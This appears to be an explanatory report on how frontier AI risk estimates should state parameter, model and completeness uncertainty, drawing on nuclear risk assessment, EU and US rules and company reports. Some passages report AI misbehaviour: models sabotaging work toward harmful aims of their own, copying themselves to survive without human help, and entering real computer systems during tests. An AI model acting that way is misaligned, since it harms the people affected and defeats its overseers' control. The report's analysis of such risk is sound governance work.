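# Uncertainty requirements for frontier AI risk estimates

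## What is a frontier AI risk estimate, and what are its three kinds of uncertainty?

A frontier AI risk estimate is a figure for the harm that one of the most capable AI models could cause, such as the number of successful cyberattacks criminals would carry out with its help each year. Developers and governments want these figures to decide whether a model is safe enough to release and which safeguards it needs. The figures are very uncertain because nobody has decades of data on AI-assisted attacks, and nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its design. Readers learn little from a published estimate of 0.01 attacks a year unless the developer also explains how far off it could be and why.

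Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty fifty years ago, when they had to estimate the probability of a reactor meltdown though no commercial reactor in the United States had melted down. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), builds risk models from event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial failure, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its possible causes. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, now sorts the uncertainty in a PRA into kinds that call for different treatment. Some of these kinds fit AI better than others.

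### From attackers and attempts to an estimate

A risk model is an explicit chain of events from a hazard (a source of danger) to a harm, with a frequency or probability for each step and a size for the harm. The risk estimate is the model's output, in units such as successful attacks, deaths or dollars per year. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building and risk estimation. It argues that the two should be tied together, because a comprehensive picture requires scenarios and weighing real trade-offs requires numbers.

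For deliberate misuse the core of the arithmetic is a multiplication. Suppose the scenario is criminal groups that use an AI model to break into small companies and lock their files for ransom. The modeller needs the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of getting through each step of the attack (entering the network, gaining administrator rights, spreading to other machines and so on), and the average loss when an attack succeeds. Then:

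expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × harm per success

Each probability is conditional, so p₂ is the chance that an attacker who has passed the first step also passes the second. The product without the last factor is the expected number of successful attacks a year, which is itself a risk estimate. A developer that models several scenarios adds up their results.

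The calculation represents the AI model's effect as uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or scale from using the model. The modeller estimates each factor twice, for attackers with and without the model. Uplift can affect any factor in the chain. Better code may raise one of the step probabilities, automation may raise the number of attempts, and a model that explains things to beginners may raise the number of actors. SaferAI, the research group where most of the paper's authors work, has built its cyberattack models this way. There are often no records to count, so the modeller uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists.

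Estimating risk is different from checking a model against a capability threshold. A capability threshold is defined by what the model can do, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The developer tests the model and applies stricter safeguards if it crosses the threshold. A risk threshold is a level of risk with which the developer or regulator compares an estimate before deciding (called an "acceptance guideline" in nuclear documents). When Touzet and colleagues surveyed public practice in late 2025, they found that attempts at risk estimation were largely limited to measuring capabilities. They argue that a capability score should be one of the inputs to a risk model. The score is not measured in units of harm, and it leaves out who the attackers are, whom they target and how the harm would come about. Two models with identical scores pose different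 risks if one is available only to vetted customers through a monitored service and anyone can download the other.

The objection is right, but a capability test is easier to check than a risk estimate. Another laboratory can rerun the test and expect roughly the same score, while nobody can rerun next year's attacks to check an estimate of their risk. Moving from capability thresholds to risk thresholds bases the decision more closely on what people care about, but it also requires many more judgements that are hard to check. A standard that requires risk estimates therefore also has to require their uncertainty.

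### Chance and ignorance

The NRC's current account of that uncertainty is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the revised edition of a report known as NUREG-1855. It first separates aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the events themselves that more knowledge would not remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

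A standby pump shows the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Engineers may know its failure rate exactly and still be unable to say whether it will start when they next need it, which is aleatory uncertainty. If they have seen only two failures in ten years, they have epistemic uncertainty about the rate itself. Attacks involve aleatory uncertainty too. Even if everybody agreed that exactly one attempt in a thousand succeeds, nobody could say whether the next thousand attempts would bring no success, one or three.

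A risk model already includes aleatory uncertainty because it consists of frequencies and probabilities. For example, "0.01 attacks a year" is a statement about chance. Drouin and colleagues therefore set aleatory uncertainty aside and devote their guidance to epistemic uncertainty, which concerns whether 0.01 is the right figure.

*Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) mentions a scheme from ecology that classes inherent randomness as epistemic uncertainty, on the ground that processes look random only because people know too little about them. That view has some force for AI misuse, because a criminal group decides whom to attack, unlike a valve that sticks. Treating attacks as random draws is reasonable when thousands of attackers act more or less separately, but much less so for a handful of states, whose plans are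 facts that other people know.

Most of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic. Touzet and colleagues attribute it to scarce historical data, large gaps in risk analysis, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and the way developers build them. An optimisation procedure fits billions or trillions of internal values to data, so no engineer has specified the parts. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced in principle, but they expect this uncertainty to last as long as developers build models this way.

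### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes in three kinds in NUREG-1855, and an analyst does something different about each.

**Parameter uncertainty** is uncertainty about the values of a risk model's inputs. In a nuclear PRA, one such input is a component's failure rate. Most events in a PRA are rare, so an analyst may have only a handful of failures to estimate from, and several rates fit the record about equally well. In an AI misuse model, a typical parameter is the probability that a moderately skilled attacker, with the model's help, gains administrator rights on a small company's network. To account for this uncertainty, the analyst replaces each point estimate, a single number, with a probability distribution over the plausible values. The analyst then carries all the input distributions through the model to get a distribution for the result, a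 step called propagation.

Uncertainty propagation can go wrong when several estimates rely on the same source. If an analyst estimates the failure probability of two valves from one set of records, and those records understate failures, both estimates will be too low. PRA analysts call this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. It is very likely to arise in AI risk models, where one small panel of specialists may estimate the probability of every step in the chain.

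**Model uncertainty** is uncertainty about which of several defensible structures or assumptions is right. Drouin and colleagues use the term only where there is no consensus and the choice is known to affect the risk model. A long-standing nuclear example is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after they lose cooling. Another is whether a safety system needs one pump or two to do its job in a given accident, which changes the logic of the fault tree as well as its numbers. The AI counterpart might be the number of attempted attacks. One modeller might hold it fixed, another might let it grow once attacks become profitable, and a third might let it fall as defenders use AI to repair their software. All three assumptions are defensible, and there is little data yet to choose between them. The usual response is sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the result under a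 different assumption to see whether the decision would change.

**Completeness uncertainty** comes from contributors to risk that the model leaves out. Drouin and colleagues note that a gap is, strictly speaking, a limit of scope, which creates uncertainty about the full range of contributors. Some gaps are known. For example, a nuclear plant may have no PRA for earthquakes or for accidents that begin while the reactor is shut down. Analysts leave a contributor out because no method exists, because money is short, because they believe its effect is negligible, or because nobody agrees on how to represent it, as with ageing equipment and the quality of a plant's management. An AI developer might model cyberattacks through its own monitored service but leave out theft of the model's weights, the file of numbers that would let a thief run the model without safeguards.

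For a known gap, the analyst can either extend the model or perform a bounding analysis, which means showing that the omitted contributor could not matter even in its worst credible case. Neither is possible for unknown unknowns, which are contributors that nobody has identified. For these, Drouin and colleagues point to the engineering measures of safety margins, several independent layers of protection ("defence in depth"), and monitoring after the decision.

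Completeness uncertainty carries over to AI less well than the other two kinds. The definition still applies, but the nuclear industry deals with the unknown part using physical barriers whose strength engineers can calculate. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that each combines probabilistic estimates with deterministic elements of this type. They concluded that current AI models are too opaque for equally strong guarantees. An AI developer therefore relies more on its risk estimate than a nuclear operator does, and has less protection if the estimate has missed something.

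### Where the lines blur

The boundary between parameter and model uncertainty is not sharp. Drouin and colleagues write that when a change in a parameter's value is little more than a subtle change in the form of the model, one can argue that "no precise distinction exists" between the two. For example, suppose one modeller of an AI risk treats the steps of an attack as independent, while another thinks that an attacker who passes the first step is probably skilled and so more likely to pass the second. Their disagreement can be treated as model uncertainty, with a separate model for each view. It can also be treated as parameter uncertainty, because the second modeller can write a single model with a correlation parameter that includes the first modeller's version as the special case where the parameter is zero.

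They still separate parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty for a practical reason. Methods for parameter uncertainty are mature. The analyst puts a probability distribution on each value, and a computer propagates it through the model. Analysts usually handle model uncertainty less formally, by picking one approach and building on it. The NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five plants included several rival models and weighted each by its credibility. Some earthquake assessments do the same, but this is not typical. NUREG-1855 calls for a check on whether any credible alternative would significantly change the assessment. An analyst can explore model uncertainty with standard tools inside the existing model if it affects only the probability of one event, but not if it affects the model's logic.

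The boundary between model and completeness uncertainty is also unclear. Drouin and colleagues class the exclusion of initiating events and hazards from a PRA as model uncertainty in one place, but give missing initiating events and hazards as examples of incompleteness in another. In practice, a reviewer gains little by arguing over how to label a particular doubt, so long as the developer has addressed it with a distribution, an alternative calculation, or a bound, or has openly stated that none of these was possible.

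### From the Reactor Safety Study to NUREG-1855

The NRC learned to make these distinctions after publishing a risk estimate that stated too little uncertainty. In 1972 its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a study of the risk of reactor accidents to the public. Stephen Hanauer, one of its technical advisers, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, which took sixty people three years and cost about four million dollars. The NRC considers it the first full-scope use of PRA.

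The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave the uncertainty of its accident probabilities as a factor of five either way. On completeness, its Executive Summary said that there was no way to prove that the analysts had considered every accident sequence, but that they were unlikely to have overlooked one that would significantly change the overall risk. The same summary compared reactors very favorably with fires, dam failures and meteorites.

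The study's reception was hostile enough for the NRC to commission an independent review under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method of event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were too narrow, in general "greatly understated". They considered a factor of five too small but could not offer a better one in the time available. They blamed thin data, an inability to quantify common-cause failures, and some poor statistics. The study team had also examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred without estimating how much uncertainty this added.

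In one calculation, the study team treated uncertainty about which of two models was right as a spread around a single value. They needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to work. The measured probability for a single rod was about one in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the probability for three is one in a trillion. If one rod failure in a hundred also causes the other two to fail, the probability is one in a million. The study team treated these two figures as the lower and upper bounds of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and took the midpoint on that scale, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues sharply criticized this, because nothing showed that the two models sat symmetrically about the truth and nothing supported the lognormal shape. An ordinary average of the same two numbers gives one in two million, which is 500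 times higher.

They also explained why this treatment is hard to apply to rival models. Averaging over models is legitimate if the set is exhaustive and the models are mutually exclusive, but in practice nobody can draw up such a set. When data are this scarce, they advised replacing the point estimate with bounds, provided the bounds are not too wide to be useful, and carrying the uncertainty through the rest of the calculation. They held that completeness is impossible in the mathematical sense, but that an analyst can show with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are missing. The reviewers disagreed on whether the study had done so. Some thought that unidentified accident sequences would at most multiply the risk by a small factor, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

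The nuclear industry only partly contested the criticism. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the utilities, concluded that the study had perhaps understated its error bounds, but not necessarily by much, according to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*. Science Applications, Inc., argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's average risk was most likely too high by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

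In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. In the statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, though it still supported wider use of PRA. It also gave its staff what amounts to an early uncertainty requirement. Anyone comparing the study's overall results with other risks had to indicate the wide range of uncertainty and note how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience can confirm. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults and grew through operator error. The study had ranked small losses of coolant and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The risk model had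 been useful for identifying important sources of risk even though its error bounds were wrong.

Bensi and colleagues credit William Vesely and Dale Rasmuson with dividing epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in the 1980s. The NRC's 1995 policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*, encouraged PRA in all regulatory matters and answered the worry that the method is too uncertain to rely on. The commission held that the uncertainties come from limits of knowledge and had already existed under the older rules, which covered them with requirements that regulators hoped were conservative. PRA had exposed some of them. Risk modelling in general exposes uncertainty at first. It reduces uncertainty, as Touzet and colleagues claim it does, only later, if people use the model to choose what to study.

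Practical instructions for handling uncertainty took even longer. A professional standard for PRA required analysts to identify and characterise uncertainties but didn't explain how. In 2003 the NRC's advisory committee asked for guidance. The NRC published it as NUREG-1855 in March 2009 and revised it in 2017 after a public workshop and a trial application. The first edition came more than thirty years after the Reactor Safety Study, even though the industry had one regulator and a few standard designs.

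The guidance has seven stages. The plant's operator and the NRC first settle whether the guidance applies to the decision (A). The operator then checks whether the PRA has the scope and detail that the decision needs (B). If something is missing and the operator neither extends the PRA nor narrows its request, it must assess whether the missing part matters (C, completeness). Next, it propagates the uncertainty of the input numbers and compares the result with the acceptance guideline (D, parameters), and looks for modelling assumptions that could alter that comparison (E, model). If the result might not meet the guideline, the operator can refine the analysis, change the request or add compensating measures (F). Finally, the NRC's staff review all of this work, and ask for more justification the closer the result is to the guideline (G). The order is not rigid, and Drouin and colleagues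 expect analysts to go through the stages more than once.

### A two-step example

The following numerical example illustrates these ideas. Its figures are invented and do not describe any real AI model or group of attackers.

Attackers with access to an AI model make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack. Each attempt has two steps, and the attack succeeds only if both do. The developer's median estimate of the success probability is 1 in 1,000 for each step. The 95th percentile is ten times higher, at 1 in 100, which means the developer sees a 5% chance that the true value is higher than that. The distribution is lognormal, which suits quantities that people know only to within a multiple. It is symmetrical in ratios, so the 5th percentile is ten times lower than the median, at 1 in 10,000. The natural logarithm of each probability has a normal distribution with mean ln(0.001)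 and standard deviation ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40.

The risk model is then a single line:

successful attacks per year = 1,000 × p₁ × p₂

The risk threshold is 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century on average. The set-up deliberately leaves open whether p₁ and p₂ rest on the same evidence. It assumes that there will be 1,000 attempts whatever happens, and that attackers have no other route to the same harm.

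## What do AI laws, codes and company reports say about uncertainty now?

In the two-step example, multiplying the two medians and the 1,000 attempts together gives 0.001 successful attacks a year, a tenth of the threshold. The developer could publish that figure, a range around it, or just the word "low". As of December 2026, the main rules for AI companies largely leave this choice to the company. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to an uncertainty requirement. Companies that sign it must allow for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they don't have to give a range for the estimate.

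### What the EU Code requires of an estimate

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms specific to these models' capabilities. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to do this. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's full text. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations.

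Signatories to the Code must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs. For each risk, they must write scenarios, model the pathways through which the risk could materialise (Measure 3.3), and estimate "the probability and severity of harm" (Measure 3.4). Reporting only a test score does not comply, so the Code requires more than the capability measurements that Touzet and colleagues found in most public practice.

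Measure 3.4 is much looser about the form of the estimate, which may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and may be given as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another "adequate" format. The Code's three examples are a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical", a verbal matrix that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a numerical matrix that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. It is encouraging that the only numerical example uses ranges, but the Code does not explain what the ends of a range stand for. One company might report its 5th and 95th percentiles while another reports the lowest and highest guesses from an expert panel, and the two ranges would look alike.

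In the two-step example, a developer would be allowed to report "low", "0.001 a year" or a full probability distribution. The regulator would need the distribution to see how likely the developer thinks it is that the true figure exceeds 0.01.

### Where uncertainty enters the Code

The Code's most explicit uncertainty requirement applies to forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers. Each signatory sorts risks into tiers and writes a safety framework describing how it manages them. In the framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and the company must justify them, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties" (Measure 1.1). Measure 3.4 has no similar requirement for estimates of harm, although almost the same wording would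 work there.

The Code deals with uncertainty about harm mainly through a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, signatories decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to account for uncertainty about the sources of risk, since a model may become more capable after the assessment, and about the safeguards, which people may get around. It also has to account for uncertainty about the assessment itself, because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past. Considering past accuracy is useful, but a company can only do so if it recorded earlier estimates that were specific enough to be proved wrong.

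The Code sets no size or unit for the margin. It requires signatories to define their tiers by model capabilities, and lets them choose whether to use risk estimates in those definitions as well. A signatory must consider its risk estimate when it decides, but need not compare the estimate with a risk threshold. A very uncertain estimate could therefore have little effect on the decision, because the signatory would be deciding mostly by capability.

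Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, detail the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). It must also include the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the model at its full capabilities. The signatory must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3).

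The same measure requires "explanations of uncertainties and assumptions" about how people would use the model and build it into AI systems. This is the Model Report's most direct uncertainty requirement, but it covers only part of the chain from hazard to harm. In the two-step example, it would cover who can use the model, with which tools, and perhaps the number of attempts, but not the probability that each step succeeds or the size of the loss.

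The Code covers the three kinds of epistemic uncertainty unevenly. Its strictest provisions on parameter uncertainty concern tests. The glossary lists large enough samples, statistical significance and repeated runs among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. These checks apply to test scores, not to the chance that an attack succeeds. On model uncertainty, no measure requires companies to repeat a calculation under a different assumption. The closest the Code comes is the list of conditions under which the justification would fail, which a careful company could use to name its most fragile assumptions.

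Completeness gets more attention, at least in the search for risks. Signatories must follow a structured process to identify risks, and must also do open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. They do not have to list the scenarios they considered and dropped, and the number and detail of scenarios need only be "appropriate".

The public gets less information than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must include a high-level description of the results and safeguards (Measure 10.2) but doesn't have to include the uncertainties, so a company could explain its doubts to the AI Office in detail and leave them out of the public summary.

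Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for both modelling and estimation. The glossary defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but it names no method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reported no consensus on what the state of the art is. It compared two leading proposals, one that estimates risk scenario by scenario and one that sets thresholds using Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked variables with a conditional probability at each link). If specialists settled on methods that produce distributions, signatories would arguably have to produce them too, without any amendment to the wording. Until then, a company can defend almost any well-documented method as state of the art.

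Critics of the Code have concentrated on this discretion. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety assessment involves taking positions on what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels providers to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The complaint is partly about model uncertainty. It slightly overstates the gap, at least for signatories, because the Code requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and to supply them if the AI Office asks (Measure 10.1). But the Office has to know what to ask for, and the public has no right to request them.

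GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also found that evaluations focus on ordinary public release and less consistently cover other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users special access. In this report's terms, the second problem is a known gap in completeness.

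### How binding the Code is

Companies must assess systemic risk under the Act even if they don't sign the Code. They can comply in another way, but GovAI notes that the Code still informs how the Commission judges the alternatives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signatories also get more legal certainty and a lighter administrative burden.

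The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026. The law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it uses technical discussions with companies first and formal powers when discussion is not enough.

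The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Several companies' models had entered real computer systems during tests that year. A regulator that asks why an assessment missed an incident is in effect asking about the assessment's uncertainty, and how much it learns will depend on what the company wrote down beforehand.

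### American rules ask for less

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. Jackson and colleagues group it with the EU Act as a law that calls for risk assessment but leaves most details of the method undefined.

SB 53 sets a threshold for the size of a catastrophic harm but not for its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law contains no requirement on uncertainty. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a company that claimed far more confidence than its evidence allowed, but such a case would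 be hard to bring because the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with a start date of January 1, 2027. The act closely follows California's approach but gives developers less time to report safety incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days in most cases. Like California's law, it has no rule on how developers should express the uncertainty of a risk assessment.

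At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence" (the administration's term for AI in general), according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted the phrase "morally binding", which suggests that the accord has little or no legal force.

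None of those three elements is a risk estimate, so the accord as reported lets each company decide how much to say about uncertainty. The next steps could change that. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Auditors need a standard to audit against, and a rule that every risk conclusion must come with its assumptions would suit them well, because they could check compliance without judging whether the conclusion is right.

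### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state their conclusions

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card or model card that describes its tests and safeguards. Some also publish separate risk reports. Several of these documents from 2025, by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, show the main forms that a conclusion about risk can take. All three companies have since released stronger models, so the ratings in these documents are out of date.

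In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, meaning the risk that the model would act on harmful aims of its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic graded the risk in words, as "very low, but not completely negligible". The report supports this grade with claims about the model's goals and abilities and about the company's monitoring, and it goes through particular routes by which sabotage could do damage. Readers can see the assumptions and dispute them one at a time, which is more than most system cards allow. The report doesn't give a probability, or a second grade for the case where one of the main claims is false.

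METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall grade of "very low", but not with every argument for it. Even so, Anthropic and METR may have had different probabilities in mind when they agreed on "very low".

Anthropic based its earlier decision about biological weapons on a capability threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, though it had not determined that the model had done so. In one trial that informed the decision, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with internet access alone scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic gave a spread of 13 percentage points around each average. This spread describes parameter uncertainty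 about uplift on a written plan, and Anthropic did not use it to estimate the probability of an attack.

In July 2025, OpenAI reached a similar position with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company assigns "High" or "Critical" capability in each of several risk categories. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI thus disclosed that it was unsure and had chosen the more cautious classification, but not how unsure it was. The framework also gives a partial list of known omissions by naming research categories, such as a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria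 for full tracking.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels". In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An alert threshold is a rough allowance for uncertainty, because the company starts to respond before it is sure that a model has reached the critical level. How good the allowance is depends on the distance between the two, and readers cannot tell from the alert alone how likely it is that the model has already reached the critical level.

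| | Form of main conclusion | Parameter uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Completeness uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 2025) | Verbal grade for sabotage; precautionary safeguards for biology | Spread on some test scores, none on the risk | Assumptions argued in prose; no alternative grade | Goes through named routes to sabotage |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT agent, 2025) | Threshold call: "High" as a precaution | No range on the risk | Doubt disclosed and resolved by caution | Framework lists research categories not yet fully tracked |
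| Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025) | Threshold call: alert threshold reached | No range on the risk | Alert set below the critical level | Framework names the risk areas it covers |

When METR, an outside evaluator, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave an interval for the model's capability but stated its conclusion about risk only in words. It estimated that GPT-5 could succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 hour to about 4.5 hours. METR judged the model unlikely to cause a catastrophe and set out the assumptions behind that view, including facts that only OpenAI could confirm.

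The last column is probably the weakest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that companies have adopted model and system cards unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Without such a list, a company cannot say which scenarios it left out.

### The argument over verbal grades

Developers have reasonable grounds for avoiding numbers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both describe the science behind their frameworks as young and expect to revise them. A probability could look firmer than the judgement behind it, and readers tend to repeat a figure without its caveats, which is roughly what went wrong with the Executive Summary of the Reactor Safety Study. A grade can also be enough to decide whether to apply stricter safeguards. The company only needs to know whether the model has crossed a threshold, and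 if it cannot tell, it can apply the safeguards anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this, and a made-up probability would probably not have improved either decision.

The argument is weaker once the stricter safeguards are in place and the question is whether they are enough. "We cannot rule it out" doesn't help answer that, because it will be true of every capable model.

People can also agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the probability it stands for. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates in the 1950s, asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they jointly approved the phrase "serious possibility" in an intelligence estimate. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. An AI company, its reviewers and a regulator could all approve a risk estimate of "very low" without discovering that they disagreed by a similar amount.

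Risk grades expressed in words also can't be added up, which matters under the EU Code because signatories must judge the overall risk as well as each separate one. Suppose a company grades five independent kinds of attack as "low", and "low" covers anything up to a 1% chance per year. The yearly chance of at least one attack could be nearly 5%, or a hundredth of that, with the same five grades. Such grades are also hard to check against events. If the company rates a risk "low" and an attack happens, the company can say that low risks sometimes materialise. That makes it difficult to build the record of past accuracy that the Code's safety margin is supposed to reflect.

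These objections apply more to undefined words than to words in general. Jackson and colleagues describe a method, developed by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others, that adapts PRA to AI and places risks in bands, with explicit documentation of the assumptions and uncertainty behind each one. If the bands have numerical limits, a company can admit that it knows a risk only to within a factor of ten and still give reviewers a specific claim to dispute.

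## How should uncertainty in the input numbers be carried through the model?

A developer that multiplies its best guesses together gets one number and no idea how wrong that number could be. Propagation means running the same risk model many times with different plausible inputs and looking at the spread of the results. The usual technique is Monte Carlo simulation. In the two-step example it works like this:

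1. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. Here, each step has a median success probability of 1 in 1,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 100.
2. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, say p₁ = 0.0004 and p₂ = 0.006.
3. It puts these values into the model and records the result, which is 1,000 × 0.0004 × 0.006 = 0.0024 successful attacks a year.
4. It repeats the second and third steps many thousands of times.

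The recorded results form the distribution of the risk estimate. Their average is the mean, and 95% of them fall below the 95th percentile.

If the computer draws the two probabilities independently, the median result is 0.001 attacks a year, the same as the product of the medians. The mean is about 0.007, seven times higher, because both probabilities are high in a few draws, which produce very large results. US nuclear guidance generally compares the mean with the threshold, a choice with its own problems. Wider distributions therefore raise the mean even when nobody's best guess changes. Something similar can happen to a verbal grade. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

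### When two inputs rest on the same evidence

Sampling the inputs independently is correct only if an error in one is unrelated to an error in the other. If the developer estimated both step probabilities from the same small set of tests, their errors are correlated. This is called state-of-knowledge correlation, and its effect on the mean can be derived in one line of algebra.

Write E(X) for the average of an uncertain quantity X over everything the analyst thinks possible. If two inputs have the same distribution but rest on separate evidence, the average of their product is the product of their averages, E(X)². If they rest on the same evidence, the analyst is really uncertain about one number that appears twice in the model, so the average of the product is E(X²). The variance of X is E(X²) − E(X)², which rearranges to:

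E(X²) = E(X)² + variance of X

The variance of an uncertain quantity is always positive, so an analyst who multiplies such inputs as if they were independent always underestimates the mean of the product. The error grows with the uncertainty.

Drouin and colleagues give the example of a system that fails only if two motor-operated valves both fail to open. The mean failure probability of a valve is 0.0015, and the mean of its square is 0.000006. Treating the valves as independent gives a mean system failure probability of 0.0015², or about 0.0000023. When both estimates come from the same set of records, the correct figure is the mean of the square, 0.000006, which is 2.7 times higher. The variance of the result is also about 50 times higher, so ignoring the correlation makes the reported range far too narrow.

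The effect is larger in the two-step example because the inputs are more uncertain than the valves:

| Successful attacks per year | Steps independent | Steps rest on the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| Median | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Mean | 0.007 | 0.050 |
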